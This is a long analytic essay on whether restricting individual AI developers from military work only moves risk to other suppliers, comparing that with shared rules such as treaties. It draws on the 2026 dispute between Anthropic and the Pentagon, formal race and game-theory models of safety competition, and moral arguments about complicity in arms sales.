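# Restricting individual developers or building shared rules as responses to the military use of AI

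## The two responses and the claim that restriction moves risk elsewhere

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations and, in some weapons, select and attack targets. People who want to limit these uses have two broad options. One is to restrict a particular actor, as when a company refuses certain military work or a government keeps a technology from a particular country. The other is to build rules and institutions that bind every important actor, for example through a law or treaty. The two can be combined, but supporters of shared rules often argue that restricting one actor achieves little because whoever replaces it will do the same thing, perhaps with less care. Whether they are right depends on facts about buyers, suppliers and rivals that both sides tend to assume.

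### What the terms cover

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, and much of it is not used to fire weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the US military uses Claude, a model made by his company, Anthropic, for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes them from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Autonomous weapons predate the current wave of AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an early example, the Israeli Harpy drone of the early 1990s,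 which found and destroyed enemy radars by itself.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on its orders, though. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Under those orders, as Just Security points out, the military is using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the orders changed, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. States have a similar working description under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which they have discussed these weapons since 2014. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets.

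Weaponisation means turning a technology built for another purpose into a means of attack. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on American controls, uses the term to cover cyberattacks and military targeting as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so much of it could happen without an army.

Many of the companies in this argument are not arms makers, but their general-purpose models can have military uses. Software that can summarise contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, so the firm that trained it for office work has a product an army wants to buy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump told US national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers.

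A civilian developer can also end up equipping armies without agreeing to it. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) gives the example of DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones. DJI has publicly opposed any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have still used them on a massive scale, including in Ukraine. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so armies can use it whether or not the developer consents.

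### Who each limit binds

An actor-specific restriction binds one named company, country or small group and leaves others free. The simplest kind is a company's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's policy forbids using its products to develop, produce or design weapons. In its dealings with the Pentagon, the company insisted on two limits: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. A competitor can still set looser terms. A company's own rules may not all cover military use, either. Anthropic also publishes a "constitution" on how its models should behave, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the company does not apply it to military deployments.

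A government can also exclude a single firm. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts after the company held to its two limits, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is an unusual case of restricting an individual developer, since the government acted against the firm for wanting limits, but it still counts because it shuts out one seller and leaves the others free to sell.

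A government can also use export controls, which ban the sale of specified technology to specified foreign buyers or require a licence for it. In AI, the obvious target is compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run large models. *The LLM Mirage* argues that compute thresholds are an unstable substitute for defining weaponisation and testing for it, though it does not dismiss compute.

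Shared governance means rules or institutions meant to bind all the relevant actors, and its forms vary in strength. Among the weakest are industry codes of conduct, such as the G7's recommendations to organisations that develop advanced AI. Political declarations are not much stronger. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the declaration from that year's AI summit in Delhi as a set of non-binding, aspirational principles that are useful for setting a tone. A national law can bind every supplier in a country, and a treaty can bind states. A treaty may also include verification, meaning checks on whether each party is complying, by methods the parties accept. Chatham House notes that nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all have binding treaties of some kind, while AI has none. Those who want an AI treaty tend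 to look to the nuclear precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes it as its main model but admits that the analogy is imperfect.

Whether a measure counts as shared depends on which group of actors is considered. If Congress forbade every American firm to sell models for use in fully autonomous weapons, that would be a shared rule among American firms, and no domestic rival could win a contract by agreeing to sell for that use. Among states, it would restrict only the United States and leave China and Russia as free as before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a view common among legal scholars that unilateral national approaches will probably prove inadequate to risks that cross borders, and that countries may loosen their standards to gain an edge. A shared rule can also restrict a single actor outside the group, as when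 every producing country joins an export control against one buyer. Anyone who calls for shared rules instead of restrictions therefore has to specify who would share them.

### The displacement argument

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave the clearest recent statement of the case against restriction in February 2026, while the Pentagon was still only threatening Anthropic. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, he argued that if the company holds firm, "the government will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else" (Rozenshtein, 2026). The argument has three premises.

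1. Demand persists. The buyer wants the capability as much after the refusal as before it.
2. Substitutes exist. Someone else can supply the capability, well enough and soon enough to matter.
3. Substitutes are at least as risky. In their hands the activity does as much harm, or more.

The claim that restriction moves risk elsewhere depends on three premises: the buyer still wants the work, another supplier can deliver it, and that supplier is no more careful than the firm that left. The activity shrinks if either of the first two is false, and the refusal has made things better if the replacement is more careful. Rozenshtein more or less states the first two premises, but the only support for the third is the word "unconstrained".

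How much the argument proves also depends on how strongly one reads that last premise. Restriction is futile if substitutes are just as risky, and harmful if they are riskier. People switch between these two claims, but Rozenshtein claimed only futility, saying that the company's stance cannot actually constrain the government. Even futility requires all of the activity to move. The displacement share is the fraction of the activity that others take over, and the relative risk is the substitute's harm per unit of activity divided by the restricted actor's. Showing that some work went to a competitor establishes only that the displacement share is above zero.

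The US military's demand for AI looks secure in 2026. The June memorandum was meant to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that officials were pressing on with a command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

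Substitutes were also easy to find. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the government within hours of the order to stop using Anthropic's models. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, attributed this to a market in which the top models are close to interchangeable. Users prefer the best model from one provider to lesser ones only about six times in ten. They added that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have had alternatives even if every large company had refused. By April, Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were calling small defence start-ups. This evidence concerns one very rich buyer seeking one kind of software in the country that makes much of the best of it. The second premise might be much less true for a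 poorer army, or for one that needs a scarce component.

The third premise has the least support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, vowed to uphold the same safety principles that had got Anthropic into trouble. If OpenAI kept that promise, the replacement would be about as constrained as the original, but Schneier and Sanders could not see how it could do so given what the administration was saying. Rozenshtein cites a case that suggests greater risk, the deployment of xAI's Grok across classified Pentagon networks despite a record of biased and misleading outputs. Neither a promise nor a poor record in civilian use is much evidence of what the replacement does in a military system.

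Rozenshtein proposes legislation. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government. It could also require reports that let the public see how the military uses AI. He argues partly from legitimacy, since nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force a fighter and then choose its missions. A law on what the military may buy also restricts demand, so the military cannot get round it by changing vendors, as it could if a single supplier refused to sell.

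A country that restricts military AI by law can still face an enemy that has no such rule, so the displacement argument also applies between states. Rival armies have their own demand and their own suppliers, which Congress cannot regulate. Contracts seldom move between states, but the fear is that the restrained country will fall behind while the dangerous activity continues elsewhere. The White House memorandum contains the third premise in this form, in its accusation that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

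Many writers take displacement as a reason to bring everyone under the same rule. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which is mostly about universities and their researchers, argues that competitors undercut those who show restraint, and proposes formal protection for people who refuse military work so that refusing is no longer a private sacrifice. Boulanin and colleagues likewise call managing AI risk a collective action problem that companies cannot solve without governments and international coordination. They may well be right that the problem is collective, but it does not follow that a shared rule is achievable.

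### The case for restricting anyway

Companies and governments can impose restrictions now, without waiting for an international agreement. A company can write a limit into its next contract, and a government can stop an export without asking the country it worries about. The treaties that govern other dangerous technologies took decades of diplomacy, and Chatham House sees little interest in that kind of cooperation from the United States or China. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Until states agree on shared rules, rejecting an imperfect restriction often means having no limit.

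A restriction that eventually fails may still delay the use it was meant to prevent. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relayed an explanation that Anthropic was then the only company whose models ran inside classified systems, and that bringing in another would be a nuisance. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time, and a buyer who has faced such a restriction once will try to avoid facing another. The June memorandum directed agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors.

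Suppliers also have a right to refuse, which *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* bases on freedom of contract and conscience, and which Rozenshtein also accepts. This argument holds even if another supplier does all the refused work. A person who will not build a weapon has not made a mistake merely because a neighbour will build it, and the same is true of a firm whose owners or staff object. The right justifies the refusal, but it does not show that refusing makes anyone safer. It also leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. Amodei conceded this in his statement, a copy of which is posted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, where he calls the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative".

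The most ambitious claim for restriction is that it can set a norm. If one firm's refusal leads its replacement to adopt the same limits, the restriction has lowered the relative risk of the substitute, and the third premise no longer holds. Altman's vow is some evidence that this can happen. But the government's next step shows how a buyer can resist. The memorandum, issued about three months later, told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit government use. The text is somewhat narrower, since it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, but it still gives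 suppliers a reason not to copy Anthropic.

Shared rules have their own dangers. Critch and Krueger (2020) favoured cooperation but gave an early warning about these dangers in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which discusses powerful AI in general rather than weapons. They defined collaborative governance as stakeholders, such as governments and companies, exchanging reliable information and commitments in the legal governance of AI. This is looser than a rule for every relevant actor, since it could involve only two of them. They expected institutions that decide together to pool their knowledge and be less likely to take a risk that only one of them would accept. But they denied that more collaboration automatically makes governance safer or more effective. Institutions that come to depend on each other can fail together, and their operations can become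 entangled and cause unexpected errors. Partners can also collude against outsiders or talk one another into the same mistake.

These problems could also arise in military settings. If a few large suppliers agreed on common terms for armies, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a cartel. If a state disarms in reliance on a treaty and its rival cheats, it is worse off than a state that never signed. Critch and Krueger left open when collaboration works better than independent governance.

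Each premise requires different evidence. Budgets, orders and new commands show whether demand persists. Evidence on whether substitutes exist, and how quickly they arrive, comes from what happened after companies turned down military work and after governments cut countries off from technology. In the government cases, researchers can check trade figures against battlefield records. Relative risk is much harder to observe because it requires comparing how two suppliers or two armies behave with the same capability, and they keep much of that conduct secret. Formal models cannot supply these quantities, but they can help work out what follows from them. The prospects of shared rules depend on whether rivals can check each other, which is partly a technical question, and on whether they would agree and then comply. The evidence on agreement and compliance comes from the history of arms control,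 the negotiations so far and, less directly, surveys of what people would support.

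## What formal models say about when restriction moves risk to others

A restriction can lower harm even if other suppliers take over most of the work, or raise it even if they take over less than all. The formula below illustrates when each happens. It uses made-up numbers and does not come from a published model.

Suppose a company does W units of some military work, and each unit does harm h on average. The company then stops, or a government makes it stop. Other suppliers take over a share s of the work, which is the displacement share, and in their hands each unit does harm h′. Total harm was W × h and is now W × s × h′, so:

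change in harm = W × (s × h′ − h)

The restriction lowers harm only if s × (h′/h) is below 1. The ratio h′/h is the relative risk.

If others take over 90% of the work and are exactly as careful as the company was, harm falls by 10%. If they do 30% more harm per unit of work, harm rises by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). The break-even relative risk is 1/s, where s is the share of the work that others take over. At 90%, the restriction increases harm if the substitute is more than about 11% more dangerous than the company. At 50%, the substitute would have to be more than twice as dangerous. So when others replace nearly all the work, small differences in care between suppliers determine whether harm rises or falls.

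Restriction can still reduce total harm for a while if the substitute takes time to get started. Suppose the work would have gone on steadily for five years, and a substitute that does 1.17 times as much harm per year needs a year to start. Harm is then 0.8 × 1.17 = 0.94 of what it would have been, a fall of about 6%. The benefit shrinks as the work continues, and after about seven years the restriction has done more harm than good. This assumes that the buyer never makes up for the lost year. If the buyer does that work later, the delay only postpones the harm.

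### The same sum for a treaty

A shared rule needs three more numbers. Let p be the chance that states adopt it, c its coverage (the share of all the harm that comes from those who join) and k the compliance rate (the share of the forbidden activity that members really give up). Some of what they give up may still pass to outsiders or cheats, so the displacement term comes back. As a fraction of all the harm:

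expected change = − p × c × k × (1 − s × h′/h)

Suppose the main powers join a treaty, so that coverage is 0.9, and compliance is 0.8. Few actors are left to take over the work, so let s be 0.1, with a relative risk of 1.3. Once in force, the treaty cuts harm by 63%. With a one-in-five chance of adoption, the expected cut is about 12.5%, and with a one-in-twenty chance it is about 3%. Now suppose a company that causes 30% of all the harm stops, and 90% of its work goes to equally careful rivals. That also cuts total harm by 3%. A treaty that will probably never be adopted can therefore reduce expected harm as much as a large company's refusal, although the refusal takes effect at once and the treaty might take a decade. The formula gives no reason to choose between them unless pursuing one lowers the chances of the other.

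Now suppose that the main powers stay out, the members cause only 30% of the harm, and suppliers outside the treaty replace 90% of what the members give up. Even if adoption is certain, harm falls by just 2.4% when the outsiders are equally careful, and rises by 4% when they do 30% more harm per unit. With p and k both set to 1, the calculation is the same as for a single company with a 30% share, so a treaty that the main powers refuse to join behaves like an actor-specific restriction, however many small states have signed it.

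### Total effort and the weakest participant

These calculations assume that harm falls in proportion to the number of actors who hold back, which is often false. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes public goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, because each tonne avoided has the same effect whoever avoids it. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because any country where the disease survived could have reinfected the rest.

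Military AI has problems of both kinds. Civilian deaths from hasty AI-assisted targeting add up across armies, so one army's care can save lives whatever the others do. Preventing the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is more like eradicating smallpox, because a single developer that publishes such a model's trained parameters undoes everyone else's restraint. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35%. Coverage of 90%, which was excellent in the treaty calculation, might achieve almost nothing here.

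The displacement argument is therefore strongest against restricting a careful firm when the danger depends on the weakest participant. But restricting the least careful actor might be the most useful thing anyone could do. A treaty has to include that same actor. As Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Barrett's work on environmental treaties suggests that such treaties succeed when their terms make it in each party's own interest to join and comply.

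### How competitors respond to each other

The displacement sum also treats the substitute's level of care as fixed. But competitors in a race decide how careful to be partly by watching one another, so restricting one can change how much care the others take.

The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which concerns the first very powerful AI rather than weapons. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it does not, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and seeing a rival do so is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins,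 while at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times enmity, e. But the change also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), so no team wants to change its choice there, or at 1 if μ/(e × n) is higher than 1. With μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the probability drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

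This is a problem for the displacement argument. Someone always wins the race, so the remaining teams fully replace any team that drops out. Yet going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, because the remaining teams have less reason to cut corners. A team can also lower the risk without dropping out. If it adds a little safety and the others do not react, it wins less often, but the races it still wins are safer, and the ones it now loses go to rivals at least as safe as it was before.

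That result depends on the teams being alike in everything except luck. If the team that leaves was unusually careful, its departure can raise the risk, and if a newcomer replaces it, nothing changes. Armstrong and colleagues also found that, although more rivals generally mean more danger, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take big risks in that situation, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

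Their most surprising result was that information can increase risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. Taken at face value, this would count against any rule that makes developers or armies disclose their capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibrium, the firms race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high. For risks in between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden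 progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close learns only that cutting corners might be worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so being seen is a deterrent. Armies and their suppliers make decisions over many years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide on this point.

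For weapons, the more worrying assumption is that whoever causes a disaster also suffers from it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because the disaster would ruin them. An army whose faulty software kills civilians abroad may lose very little, and it would then behave as if the risk were low, however many people died. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves the shared disaster out of each country's objective. A country's security in that model is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. This result depends on leaving out the shared disaster, but for many military uses that assumption may not be far off.

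There may also be no race to win. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly concern arms races and winner-takes-all contests. A better system for finding targets helps only until the other side has one too, so it is not a winner-takes-all prize. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and a lead that disappears so quickly is a poor reason to give up safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others.

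Restraint can also slow the substitute down, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy once the leader stops. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both numbers as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, both could be true if the follower initially got about 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If that were realistic, stopping would gain more time than the size of the lead suggests.

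But in Gan's model, some domestic rules lowered the leader's own probability of catastrophe while raising the world's, because they slowed the leader late in the race, when the follower could catch up at a high level of capability. Slowing the follower's research or copying instead lengthened the time it needed to catch up. A pause by both countries avoided handing the lead to either, provided they could afford enough monitoring to deter cheating.

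### Voluntary commitments and sanctions

A regulator who wants competitors to be careful can punish everyone who cuts corners, or can let competitors make binding promises and punish only those who break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches using evolutionary game theory. Players in such models tend to copy whoever is doing better, and do not work out the best strategy in advance.

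In one model, pairs of developers race over many rounds. Safe work costs money and moves a developer one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and is faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers do better as a group by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below about 33%, and they do take it. Above about 78%, they learn to work safely without any rule. Between those figures, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

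A rule is therefore useful only in the middle range of risk. Punishing all unsafe work also discourages work with a risk below 33%, where the risk is worth taking. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) explored sanctions and rewards in the same race. To apply sanctions only where they help, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and nobody knows that for a new technology.

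Voluntary commitments can avoid this problem. Two developers can agree beforehand to work safely, and if one signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A developer that never signs is not punished. In the simulations, risk-taking survived where it was good for the group, and unsafe work in the middle range was usually less common than under punishment alone. Cheats could still persist, though, when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat.

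In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign an agreement, work safely with others who signed, punish those who broke the agreement, and work unsafely with everyone else. This is much closer to "we will stop if you do" than to a lone refusal like Anthropic's. A developer that worked safely without any agreement did best only when the risk was high enough to make safety in its own interest.

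Han and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. That is reasonable for a firm that goes out of business when its product fails. With weapons, the developers' payoffs don't include the harm to the people who get hurt, so a risk that benefits developers as a group could be terrible for everyone else. Leaving those who never sign unpunished would then be a mistake, and compulsory sanctions look much better. The scheme also requires the parties to notice cheating, which may be difficult with software.

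People do not necessarily behave as either kind of model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 338 people who played a similar race online in pairs. Players chose unsafe work about as often when its maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted a difference before the experiment. Players' attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices, as the researchers had expected they would.

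They found only afterwards, when looking through the data, that people were more likely to work unsafely when their rival had just done so and when they were falling behind. The effect of race position was less certain, since its main coefficient was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so in that one. If the pattern is real, it supports both sides of the argument. One actor's restraint might make its rival more careful and so lower the relative risk, but an actor that falls behind because of its restraint would be tempted to give it up.

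### "If I do not, someone else will"

People also use displacement as a moral excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975 through several cases, including a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, describes him as defending the view that only consequences matter, so taking the job is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But Glover thought that choices often only appear to make no difference.

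One mistake is to treat a tiny contribution to harm as no contribution. Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a lunch of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every plate. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food, and Glover counts each bandit as having done one lunch's worth of harm. By the same reasoning, a firm whose software plays a small part in a brutal campaign cannot treat its share of the harm as zero.

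The bandit example does not settle the case of the weapons scientist, because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans on the plates, whereas if the scientist stays at home, someone else makes the weapon. Glover's point about side effects matters more for the scientist. Some actions set off what Glover calls spirals, as when a political party loses support, looks hopeless and so loses more. An engineer's refusal could have a similar effect if it encouraged colleagues to refuse until the laboratory had trouble hiring.

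Governments also use this excuse. According to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will*, American arms sales policy is based on the assumption that partners who cannot buy from the United States will turn to its competitors. British ministers went further in defending arms sales for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, claiming that the sales gave Britain influence over how the Saudis fought. Christensen argues in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* that without British weapons, the Saudis might have fought less brutally, fought on with no outside influence, or bought from a "Backup Supplier". Christensen thinks the last is the most plausible, in which case the ministers' defence works only if the backup supplier would have restrained the Saudis less than Britain did.

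Christensen accepts that taking part can sometimes be justified because the substitute would be worse. Suppose Anne and Ben can each throw a gun to Chris, who will fire at a terrorist in a crowded market with whichever gun he gets. Shooting would be wrong because it would endanger too many bystanders, but Anne's gun is more accurate, and if she throws it, Ben will not throw his. It seems permissible for Anne to throw hers. A careful AI company with a reckless competitor could defend a military contract in the same way.

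The seller would have to show that its involvement made the customer more careful, by enough to outweigh the harms of taking part. In the British case, Christensen thinks those harms were large. An extra seller can push prices down, so the buyer gets more weapons. The displacement share can therefore be below 1 even when every remaining supplier is eager to sell. A country that keeps selling is also badly placed to persuade others to stop. It also signals to the regime that sales will continue whatever the regime does, which adds to the harm done by other sellers sending the same signal. The Saudis went on waging a vicious war, and Christensen concludes that Britain's influence had not done nearly enough good to justify the sales.

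Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, examines the more modest claim that a sale makes no difference. When police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said its origin was immaterial because the police could have bought it from the United States. To support this, Hammond would have needed to know not just that other sellers existed, but also how much gas the police wanted and when, and whether others could have supplied it in time and at the same price. Britain sometimes issues export licences with no limit on quantity and keeps no record of the value sold, which makes this impossible to know. Christensen argues that even if the police would have had just as much gas without Britain, the protesters could reasonably feel insulted that Britain was willing to sell it, and that another seller's willingness would not cancel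 that harm.

Refusing can also signal restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state developing powerful AI that wants to convince a rival it would not abuse a decisive advantage, so that the rival does not attack first. To do this, the state can restrict its own future actions or accept losses of various kinds. A refusal that loses a company its contracts is likewise more believable than a promise, but it gives a foreign government little information about what the company's own government will do.

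The complicity argument does not depend on any of these effects. Christensen describes a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim, a passing traveller, some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it still seems plainly wrong for Jim to accept. Many arms exporters differ from Jim because they only want the money, which they get even if nobody ever fires the weapons. A company that adapts a model to choose targets may be somewhat closer to Jim, since the customer is paying for attacks that work. Complicity therefore gives people a reason to refuse even when s × (h′/h) is above 1. But someone who refuses for this reason and expects a worse replacement is accepting more harm to others in order to avoid taking part.

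## What happened when AI companies refused military work

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each refused military work that the customer still wanted. Google left a Pentagon drone-video project after a staff revolt in 2018, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and Anthropic held to its two limits in 2026. These cases are rough natural experiments, because outsiders could see what the customer did after a supplier refused. But there are only three, and none has a comparison group. They also became public through leaks, protests and lawsuits. If a customer accepted a refusal and dropped the idea, hardly anyone would know, so the known cases probably overstate how often customers turn to another supplier.

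### How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon got its own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection among the uses this policy allowed. The policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

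In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. Each company agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and one stated aim was to refine the models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast some doubt on the limits these companies later defended in public. That may be right, but an autonomous system can be an unarmed reconnaissance drone, and the government blacked out the descriptions of later additions to the contracts.

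That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The order was a kind of shared rule, since it applied to every supplier, but its purpose was to stop suppliers from setting their own limits.

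Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's worries "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not give in by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems through a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

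On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on them. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had formally notified Anthropic of the designation (Fortune, 2026). By then the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies not involved in the dispute had also stopped using Claude.

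On 1 May the Pentagon announced that it had cleared eight firms to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. Some had yet to finish their contracts.

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had left Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the work in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that US forces use for targeting, had moved "months ago". A Marine Corps colonel had already said in March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar,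 said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael had run the negotiations and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reason to make the move sound easy.

The courts disagree about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the ban and the designation were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, but on 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that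 it would agree to do so.

### What the switch proves

The Pentagon still wanted the software and found others to supply it, so the first two premises of the displacement argument held up well. Replacing Claude took some time. In February an official conceded that the military would struggle to do so quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work still used them nine days after the deadline.

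The Pentagon kept using Claude until its replacement was ready, so these months were not a pause. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, after the ban, US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. A refusal gains time only if the supplier withdraws the product before the customer has another. Anthropic did not want to do that, and could not have, because it cannot switch off a model once the Pentagon has it.

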